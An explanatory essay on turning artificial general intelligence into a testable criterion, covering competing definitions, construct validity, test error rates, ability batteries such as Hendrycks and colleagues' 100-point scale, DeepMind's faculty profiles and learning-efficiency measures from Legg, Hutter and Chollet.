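# Testing for artificial general intelligence: what would convince observers

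## What turning AGI into a test requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the breadth of human intelligence. People disagree about how much breadth a system needs and which humans to compare it with, so they can look at the same system and reach different conclusions about whether it is AGI.

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. When reporters asked whether this was the arrival of AGI, the company's president, Greg Brockman, answered, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Android Authority, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He named no test that the model had passed and left users to decide whether it qualified (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), so readers had nothing to check his claim against.

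### The term and its wordings

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud used it for AI systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, which could pick up general knowledge, think with it, and take over from people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Gubrud added that such systems need not be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle.

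The name spread by another route. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and disliked their working title, "Real AI". Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* and admits that the term is weak, since no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means. Legg and a co-author once collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. The term caught on anyway. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that researchers adopted it out of frustration with projects like the chess computer Deep Blue, which mastered a single task.

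Three definitions of AGI are in common use. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Reference works often define it as a system that can do most cognitive tasks a human can. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AGI should match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

These definitions set different requirements. The Charter's wording includes physical work, if it is valuable enough, and requires autonomy. The second wording drops the physical world. According to Mitchell, definitions of AGI did so after robots kept failing at chores like folding laundry, then narrowed further to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The third wording compares the system to a kind of person instead of listing tasks. A model that reasons and recalls facts as well as a graduate,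 but needs fresh instructions every hour, could satisfy the third wording and fall well short of the first. OpenAI has itself used more than one definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy.

The wordings also fail to distinguish the range of a system's abilities from its level of skill. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with those early models, since users could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, who helped to start the AGI movement, thinks it has not arrived yet, because a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first.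 The two could agree on every existing test score and still disagree about AGI, because they use different criteria for it.

### Scores and what they stand for

An operational definition of a property specifies a procedure to carry out and the result that counts as having the property. For example, "she has a fever" becomes "a thermometer under her tongue reads 38 degrees Celsius or more". Anyone with a thermometer can then check whether the claim is false, which is the appeal of operational definitions.

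Many tests for AGI have been proposed. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes four of them in rough order of difficulty. In the coffee test, a robot must enter an average American house and work out how to make coffee, which includes finding the machine, the buttons and the cupboard where the coffee is. Another test requires a robot to enroll at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. Observers can see whether a robot fails these tests, even if they disagree about whether the tests capture general intelligence.

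Most people care about the coffee task only because of the property it is supposed to reveal. Psychologists call the property that a test is meant to measure the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the test's score reflects the construct and not something else. A thermometer held near a radiator can give an accurate reading, but that reading is not a valid sign of fever.

Chess is the standard example of how this goes wrong in AI. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. Deep Blue later beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but could do nothing except play chess. As MIRI's essay points out, the early researchers had seen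 this danger. Newell and colleagues allowed that a machine might play chess by some trick that worked superbly but had little in common with human thinking, just as a wheel has little in common with a leg.

Chess looked like a good test of intelligence because it is a reasonable one for people. A person gets good at chess by using memory, planning and concentration, which are useful for much else, so the score indicates something about the person's other abilities. Nobody can assume the same of a machine that reached that score in a different way. Mitchell makes this point about the SAT and the bar exam, which cannot distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. In Mitchell's view, a machine will not necessarily be able to do what a person with the same score can do. The ARC Prize Foundation is similarly cautious about its own test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of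 game-like puzzles that come without instructions. Astra's score on it was close to perfect, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the foundation's view that this does not prove AGI, because closed, deterministic puzzles leave out the open-endedness of the real world.

### Two ways to be wrong

A test can produce false positives, where a system passes without having the property being tested, and false negatives, where a system has the property but fails. Deep Blue is a false positive under the chess criterion. The coffee test would produce false negatives among systems without bodies, as it would among people who cannot move their arms. A criterion is sufficient for the property if it has no false positives, and necessary if it has no false negatives.

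How much a test result should change an observer's confidence depends on how often the test fails systems that are AGI and how often it passes systems that aren't. If *s* is the chance that an AGI passes and *f* is the chance that a system that isn't AGI passes, then by Bayes' rule a pass multiplies the observer's odds that the system is AGI by *s*/*f*, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). An observer who starts out 10 percent confident has odds of 1 to 9. If *s* is 90 percent and *f* is 30 percent, a pass triples those odds to 1 to 3, which is 25 percent confidence. If *f* is 1 percent and *s* stays the same, a pass raises the observer's confidence to about 91 percent.

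Making the test very hard does not solve the problem. If an AGI has a 10 percent chance of passing (*s*) and any other system has a 0.1 percent chance (*f*), a pass is as persuasive as before, raising the observer's probability that the system is an AGI from 10 percent to about 92 percent. But a failure lowers it only to 9 percent. Enthusiasts can therefore dismiss a failure on such a test, just as sceptics can dismiss a pass on a test that chess computers also pass. A test can persuade both groups only if passing it is close to both necessary and sufficient for AGI.

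Nobody knows *s* or *f* for any test of AGI. A doctor can find the error rates of a quick cancer test by comparing its results with biopsies. AGI has no equivalent check, because observers disagree about which systems count as AGI. They do agree that ordinary people, who have general intelligence if anything does, should pass, and that calculators and chess programs should fail. Some proposals get even these cases wrong. In its essay, MIRI considers a test made up of vocational exams for a long list of economically important jobs, and doubts that any single human could pass it. A test that gets the agreed cases right can still misjudge the systems in between, which are the only ones people argue about.

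### Six choices inside one phrase

Under the second wording, an AGI "matches humans at most cognitive tasks". Someone has to make at least six decisions before that becomes a test a system can fail.

A test for AGI needs a set of tasks, but no census of cognitive tasks exists, and it is unclear what counts as a single task, since arithmetic could be one entry on the list or a thousand. In 2023, to make the idea of AGI less vague, researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, published a scale of AI performance that runs from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and placed ChatGPT at "Emerging AGI". Scientific American notes that the paper did not specify which tasks, or how many, make a system general, or how to set the human benchmark.

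The next decision is which humans to compare the system with. They could be median adults, well-educated adults or the best experts in each field. The test must also specify when they lived, because a comparison with the average person of 1700 would be a different test. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist, observes that schoolchildren who pass calculus are doing something that was out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, without necessarily being any more intelligent. Goertzel goes further and calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

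A test must also define "most" tasks, which could mean 51 percent or 95, and settle whether brilliance in one area makes up for failure in another. AI systems tend to be far above human level in some areas and below it in others. MIRI's essay describes an extreme case, a "Kludge AI" assembled from the best narrow programs, which would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at the majority. The essay acknowledges that individual people have somewhat similar profiles, but argues that the Kludge AI falls short because it would not necessarily be able to apply what it learns in one domain to another. A count of tasks passed would not directly show whether a system can do this.

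The fourth decision concerns tools, particularly the harness, which is the software around a model during a test. It controls what the model sees, remembers and can do, and it can have a large effect on scores. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 percent with the standard one, which removes that reasoning after every move. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports both figures and gives a sensible case for each setup. People remember what they have just tried, so perhaps a model should too, but the standard harness tests models from different companies under the same conditions.

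The number of attempts and how they are scored matter about as much. A system that succeeds 70 percent of the time on each independent try has a 99.8 percent chance (1 − 0.3⁵) of succeeding at least once in five tries, which is the relevant figure for someone who can check the answers and keep a good one. An employer who has to rely on the work unchecked will care more about the chance that all five tries succeed, which is 17 percent (0.7⁵).

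Last, someone has to judge the answers. An answer key works for equations but hardly at all for a legal brief or a piece of advice. Experts can grade those, but they disagree with one another, and they may grade an answer differently if they know it came from a machine.

### One system, two verdicts

An invented example shows how the choices can affect the result. Two panels test a system called K on the same 100 tasks. Both allow one attempt at each task, use the same graders, and take "most" to mean more than half. K matches humans at a task if its success rate is at least as high as theirs. The success rates are as follows.

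| Kind of task | Number of tasks | K with notes and software | K alone | Median adult | Experienced practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short written and mathematical tasks | 45 | 95% | 90% | 60% | 85% |
| Reading plans and diagrams | 35 | 85% | 55% | 80% | 90% |
| Projects that last a week | 20 | 20% | 5% | 40% | 85% |

The first panel reasons that K should have notes and software because people work with them, and that "humans" with no qualifier means ordinary people. It therefore compares the third column with the fifth. K matches the median adult on the short tasks and the diagrams, which make up 80 of the 100 tasks, so it passes comfortably.

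The second panel wants to know what the model can do by itself, and thinks its work should be compared with that of people who do the same work for a living. It compares the fourth column with the last, finds that K matches practitioners only on the 45 short tasks, and fails K.

Either change alone would have been enough to reverse the result. K with its software matches practitioners at 45 tasks, and K alone matches the median adult at the same 45. K could also fail the first panel's test with the same tools and the same human comparison group. Suppose the panel weights each task by the time a person needs for it, with one hour for each short task or diagram and 40 hours for each project. The 80 tasks at which K matches people then make up 80 of the 880 hours, about 9 percent. Weighting by time is reasonable for anyone interested in AGI for the work it could do.

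Neither panel has made a mistake that the other could point to, and the phrase they started from cannot settle the matter because it doesn't address any of the points on which they disagree. A measurable criterion for AGI therefore needs reasons for its choices as well as a procedure, and the main proposals rest on different reasons. Some researchers would score a system on a set of tests covering the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people. Others consider the skills a system already has weak evidence and would measure how fast it learns something new. A third group favors open questioning, because a system cannot prepare for a questioner who is free to ask anything. Those who care most about economic effects would give the system real work and see whether clients accept the result. Critics of all these proposals argue that no behavior could be decisive, since very different inner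 workings can produce the same behavior.

Some people who want a test insist that observers specify in advance which test and what score would change their minds, so that nobody can move the threshold once a system has reached it. Some hope that the ages at which infants and children acquire abilities will provide a natural scale, but critics reply that machines do not acquire abilities in that order. If a system passes one respectable test and fails another, some would let an appointed body decide, while others would report the separate results without a single verdict.

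## Scoring a system against human abilities

Psychologists have tested human abilities for over a century, so anyone comparing a machine with people can start from existing tests. This is the main argument for a battery, a set of tests that covers several abilities and reports the results together. People are also the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, so their abilities are a sensible guide to what "general" should include. A battery is also harder to pass by a trick than a single test. Deep Blue, for example, would have earned full marks for chess but none for vocabulary. Information Age's *openai says the agi era is here experts disagree* reports that, after Astra's release, the computer scientist Toby Walsh said the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

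*Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, was an early scale for scoring AI systems against human abilities. It grades how well a system performs and, separately, whether it is narrow or general. Its four middle levels, according to Scientific American, are Emerging, Competent, Expert and Virtuoso. METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes an Emerging system as one that matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks. A Competent system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd credits a later paper with replacing the scale's vague "wide range" of tasks with a list.

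### Where the list comes from

The later paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a widely used account of how human abilities are related. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of large language models, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who works on CHC theory. People who disagree about much else in AI therefore support the criterion.

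CHC theory rests on factor analysis. Researchers give many different tests to many people, then look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. People with large vocabularies usually know a lot of general facts, and people who cross out letters quickly tend to be quick in other ways. The theory calls these clusters broad abilities. Each contains narrower ones, such as induction or associative memory. General intelligence is at the top, because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this scheme, explicitly or implicitly.

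The clusters describe how abilities vary among people, and, as chess showed, machines may vary differently. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, so they weight every broad ability equally instead of counting reasoning more heavily, even though reasoning tests predict a person's other scores well. They use CHC theory as a well-researched checklist of abilities.

### One hundred points

The battery has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that earns all 100 points counts as an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

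| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words, comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, other people's beliefs, planning, adapting to new rules | 0 | 7 |
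| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas quickly and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
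| Speed | Quick reading, writing, comparing, reacting | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The rules for earning points vary by domain. Science is worth 2 points. A system earns one by scoring 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement (AP) exam in physics, chemistry or biology, which American students take for college credit. It earns the other by doing the same in a second subject. A third subject adds nothing, because the aim is to test for a decent knowledge of science, not all of it. In algebra, solving problems at the level of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, earns one point, and solving competition problems earns another.

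Induction is worth 4 points and is tested with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles, each with a version in pictures and a version in words, and compare the system's average result with the scores of a human population. For each version, the system earns nothing below the 50th percentile, 1 point from the 50th to the 90th, and 2 points above the 90th. GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points.

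To test long-term storage, the examiner presents material, gives the system 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks about the material in a new session. It might be a 3,000-word story, a phone number or a list of 10 to 20 words, of which the system must recall at least 90 percent. In another test, the examiner states a punctuation preference and checks a week later whether the system still follows it without a reminder. Both models scored zero on storage. They also earned none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts, which are awarded if a system hallucinates on fewer than 5 percent of a set of short factual questions.

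Passing some of the listed benchmarks is necessary but not sufficient for a point, while passing others is sufficient if the examiner has checked that the system didn't memorize the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that they are specifying tasks, not a fixed collection of questions, and that anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This protects the battery from saturation, which happens when systems score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them. But the grading then depends partly on the grader's judgment, so two careful graders could reach different totals for the same system. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whose grading they find reasonable.

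In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the battery still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its totals don't directly measure Astra or the other models now under debate. Some of the gaps have probably narrowed. For example, GPT-5 missed the single point for adapting when the rules of a task change without warning. The paper relates this ability to ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra later came close to a perfect score. But even if Astra earned that point, its total would rise by only 1.

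Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the consultancy Forrester classes Astra as an early form of "competent" AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools, although its learning lasts only for a session. The AGI Society, which promotes research in the field, concluded that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is an AGI. Its review separated tests of Astra itself from results for earlier models and from abilities for which it found no comparable test. A battery is meant to supply those missing tests, since an untested ability may be either present or absent.

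### Adding the points up

A high total score can hide a serious gap in one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 percent but has no long-term memory storage, so it would have to relearn its situation in every conversation. They recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total.

The problem comes from the arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of averages that can be made less forgiving. For domain scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the average with exponent *p* is

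((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *p* falls towards 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1. Applied to three invented systems, the formulas give these results, in percent:

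| Scores in the ten domains | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 in all ten | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 in eight, 0 in two | 80 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| 100 in eight, 10 in two | 82 | 63 | 10 | 61 |

The system that scores 0 in two domains has the same mean as the one that scores 80 everywhere. Its geometric mean and lowest score are both zero, the same as for a system that can do nothing. The last row shows a weakness of the geometric mean, which can make a barely noticeable improvement look like a breakthrough. Raising the two zero scores to 10 adds 2 points to the mean but 63 to the geometric mean.

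GPT-5 scores zero on one of the ten human abilities, so its geometric mean is zero. Fourati reports 16 percent because the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With a number a million times smaller, the result would be 4 percent. Fourati's own measure is 7 percent for GPT-4 and 24 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5 solves between 10 and 18 percent of the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 test, depending on the version, and Fourati argues that 24 percent fits this result better than the mean does. This is weak support, because a share of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are on different scales, so there is no reason for them to agree.

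A better way to choose a formula is to ask how many abilities a typical task needs. Suppose a system is perfect in eight domains and useless in two. If each task needs only one domain, and tasks are spread evenly over the ten, the system can do 80 percent of them, as the mean suggests. If each task needs two different domains picked at random, it can do 62 percent. The figure falls to 47 percent with three domains, 22 percent with five, and zero with all ten. The mean is about right for quiz questions but far too high for long projects, which need memory, planning and perception together. Researchers could measure how often real tasks combine abilities, but neither paper does so.

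The choice of formula matters only when the threshold is below 100 percent, because every formula gives 100 percent when all ten domains are full and less when any is not. ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* reports that Adam Khoja, who helped write the battery, put the chance of a model scoring at least 95 percent at 50 percent by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030. A system could average 95 percent with only half the points for long-term storage. According to ZDNet Korea, the researchers think that continual learning, which the storage domain measures, is the only missing ability that needs a research breakthrough, and that ordinary engineering can supply the rest. A system that passes a 95 percent threshold is therefore most likely to have a remaining gap in storage, the hardest domain.

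### Profiles instead of a total

Google DeepMind's more recent proposal drops the total score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier efforts, including the 2025 battery, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Unlike the 2025 list, the framework treats attention and metacognition as separate categories but not mathematics, and it measures speed across all the faculties.

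Evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The tasks should be held out, meaning the developers have never seen them, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. Evaluators then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms in each faculty. The resulting ten percentages, with margins of error, make up the system's profile.

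Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. In one, the system scores below the human median in at least one of ten faculties. They expect such a system to struggle with some real tasks, and they think it would clearly fail to match the generality of human intelligence. But most people have this profile too. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, only 1 person in 11 would do so. The profile is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, although it is good evidence of a weakness.

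Another system might beat the median in all ten faculties, which would make it a more consistent all-rounder than most people. Its profile still would not show that it could hold down a job. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish how the faculties relate to performance on real tasks, and they recommend separate tests for any system that a company plans to deploy. A faculty score can also hide gaps, because it combines many tasks. Fourati found that GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning in the 2025 battery is 70 percent by the mean but 19 percent by a weighted geometric mean, because the model scored zero for adaptation.

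The most impressive of the three profiles reaches the 99th percentile in every faculty. Under the same assumptions about correlation, about one person in 100,000 would do as well. Such a system could match almost anyone in the sample at anything on the test. It might still fall short of the best specialists, since a representative sample of 1,000 adults may not include a research mathematician. Burnell and colleagues say even this result would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from it. They considered requiring the system to equal the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate because the maximum depends on who happened to take part.

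### What the contest produced

A profile needs tests for all ten faculties, and many of those tests do not exist yet. DeepMind and Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, therefore held a public contest for five faculties with especially few good tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced $200,000 in prizes and a submission period from March 17 to April 16. Lothian (2026), a contest entrant, writes in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* that the contest was a response to existing benchmarks mixing recall with reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or recognized an old one.

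Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won one of the prizes for executive functions. Its co-creator, who blogs as zxsimon, describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, a player gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may need a new plan. In the battle games, the player must discover which creatures beat which, and either those relationships or the opponent's behavior can change. Each of the eight variants has 100 scenarios.

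In one farm game, a Claude Haiku model had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but decided that it must finish what it had started and kept building. In a battle game, a small Qwen model found an ideal matchup on its third turn but kept retesting worse ones until about turn 13, when the relationships reversed. A single percentage would not distinguish a model that fails to notice a change from one that notices but sticks to its plan.

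Turn Bench is still some way from meeting the framework's requirements. Only five people tried the games, and although they all found them easy, five is too few to provide the percentiles that a profile needs. To save money, the software awards a win in the farm games as soon as the model switches to the right strategy, without checking that it follows through, although models that switched nearly always did. zxsimon also doubts that the scores predict performance on real work, and says that the results have not been shown to hold up when the wording of the prompt changes. A model might also score below its ability if the prompt doesn't draw that ability out. The contest produced a promising way to observe one faculty, but a full profile would need comparable tests for all ten and many more human testers.

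### Which people to compare with

Some critics complain that many definitions of AGI exclude most human beings. If a system must do whatever any person can do, it must be able to do Einstein's work, which almost nobody could. People who use such a definition can describe AGI as human-level and then call it distant because machines cannot do what only a few humans can. These critics would call a system an AGI if it reasoned about new problems as well as an average person.

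The 2025 battery is less extreme, but the complaint still applies. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring a well-educated adult, not the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults. Yet full marks for induction require a score at or above the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices. A 5 on an AP exam is often around the 80th percentile of those who sit it, and plenty of graduates would fail to recall 18 words out of 20 after two days. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100 percent describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test, and that a college degree would not be enough. DeepMind's sample is closer to the general population, but it excludes adults who never finished secondary school, whose general intelligence nobody doubts.

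Others reply that a definition which includes most humans is useless. People have worried and hoped about AGI because it might do things few people can, such as making scientific discoveries or running large organizations. If commentators announced AGI when a system reached the level of the average adult, readers would expect the consequences they had heard about for years, and those might not follow. Critics of this higher bar answer that a system as capable as the best humans already has another name, superintelligence. They also fear that if people keep saying "not AGI yet" until a machine equals a genius, the public will miss how much has already changed.

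The two sides are partly answering different questions. A test for general intelligence should set its threshold low enough for most ordinary people to pass. To judge whether a system could transform science, however, the right comparison is with working scientists, and a median score on ten faculties is nearly irrelevant. One compromise compares a system with the median adult after a month of training in the task. Most people don't know the rules of chess, but could learn to play a passable game in a month. This standard avoids demanding genius without giving a system credit merely for outperforming people who have never tried the task. It would be expensive, because somebody would have to train the comparison group for every task.

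### Could a real AGI fail?

A system might have general intelligence and still score below 100 percent, as some people would. A blind historian would lose the 10 points for visual processing and most or all of the 4 for visual working memory. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories, so he would have earned very little for long-term storage, yet he scored above average on intelligence tests. Neither the historian nor Molaison lacked general intelligence, so failing part of the battery does not prove that a machine lacks it.

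Requiring full marks everywhere also makes accidental failures likely. The battery scores 47 abilities across ten domains, and a system with an independent 99 percent chance of full marks on each would have only a 62 percent chance of full marks on all of them. A score of 100 percent is therefore more convincing as a sufficient condition for AGI than as a necessary one. A system that reached it without having trained on the test would be hard to dismiss. A system that scored 93 percent could be an AGI with the equivalent of poor eyesight or a system with a crippling gap, and only its profile of scores would help to tell which.

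A related objection concerns external tools such as internet search, which Hendrycks and colleagues switch off for the memory tests. GPT-5 scored zero for storage and for avoiding invented facts under this rule, although the battery allows search for questions about current affairs. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for a system's use of one strength to cover for a weakness elsewhere. Feeding a model an enormous text at every step can stand in for long-term memory, but it takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it breaks down once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated information. Search can hide a model's inability to reliably recall what it learned in training.

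Critics ask why the battery allows some contortions, in which a system uses a strong ability to support a weaker one, but not others. GPT-5's scores come from its "Auto" mode, which can work through a problem in writing before it answers. The battery allows this, although it uses writing to support a weaker ability. Inefficiency is a weak reason to draw the line there, since training a large language model is an extremely inefficient way to acquire knowledge. A system could also consist of several parts, none of them intelligent alone, and testing it with one part switched off would be like testing a person with part of the brain removed.

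Whether a ban on tools is fair depends on what the examiner wants to measure. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can look up historical events, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of its search skills. A ban therefore makes sense if the examiner wants to test memory alone. Burnell and colleagues recommend including any built-in tools when judging the whole system, partly because companies often don't disclose how their products work and the parts may be impossible to separate. People in the comparison group should then have the same tools.

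The hardest case is a system that writes notes to itself and rereads them later. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept a memory module that continually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers set during training. They do not say whether a file of notes inside the product counts as an external tool, so the score could differ by up to 10 points depending on how a grader reads the rule. Their argument that workarounds break down over weeks suggests a way to avoid this ambiguity. If they are right, a test lasting weeks would reveal the breakdown even with every tool switched on, and a system that still remembered its instructions at the end would have the ability the test is meant to measure. The version without tools would still help engineers identify which part of the system provides the memory.

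## Testing how fast a system learns something new

Most of the points in a test battery are given for what a system already knows. A system that earns full marks in physics after reading ten textbooks gets the same score as one that read ten million pages. Some researchers think this measures the wrong thing, because they see intelligence as the ability to work out what one does not yet know, and skills as only its products.

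The best-known version of the argument is in François Chollet's 2019 paper. *On the Measure of Intelligence* contrasts two old definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky's, from 1968, was about machines performing tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy's, in a later paraphrase, was about tasks that machines "have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". The chess computer Deep Blue meets Minsky's definition but not McCarthy's, because its engineers had done most of the learning before it played a game. Chollet says that developers can reach any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge or adding training data.

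### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already put a similar idea into mathematics. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set *E*.

The agent, π, is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that produces observations and rewards in response to those actions, such as a maze or a card game. *E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes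 it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all the environments in *E*.

The weights reward agents for following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests also reward this. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the examiner expects 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

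Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to learn them from its rewards, and a slow learner misses out on reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent earns a reward whenever it switches between "up" and "down", and the reward halves every turn. An agent that misses the first five rewards has lost 31/32 of the total. Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's full measure, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a tiny weight. They show that it would score lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

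Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment means ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell which of those run forever. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) attempts a practical test, but an approximation still depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language changes *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small. But a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million, so testers using different languages could rank the same two agents differently.

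The choice of weights is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Chollet objects to any universal scale, because human intelligence is itself specialized. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. Because AGI is defined by comparison with people, the universal measure is seriously flawed as a criterion for it. A machine could beat every person on the measure and still be unable to hold a conversation, since conversation takes a long program to describe and therefore has almost no weight.

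### Skill for a given amount of experience

Chollet's own definition keeps the emphasis on learning but limits it to tasks that matter to people. A system's intelligence is how efficiently it learns new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (the practice it gets) and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. If two systems have the same priors and the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

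A fair test therefore has to control for the knowledge test-takers start with. Chollet starts from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which holds that people are born with assumptions about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and basic geometry. His test relies only on those assumptions. It has no words or arrows, because people have to learn what those mean.

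*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. A retired judge who is hopeless with a new phone may still reason superbly about a difficult case. This is a reason to treat learning speed as one of several requirements for AGI. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition.

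### From grids to games

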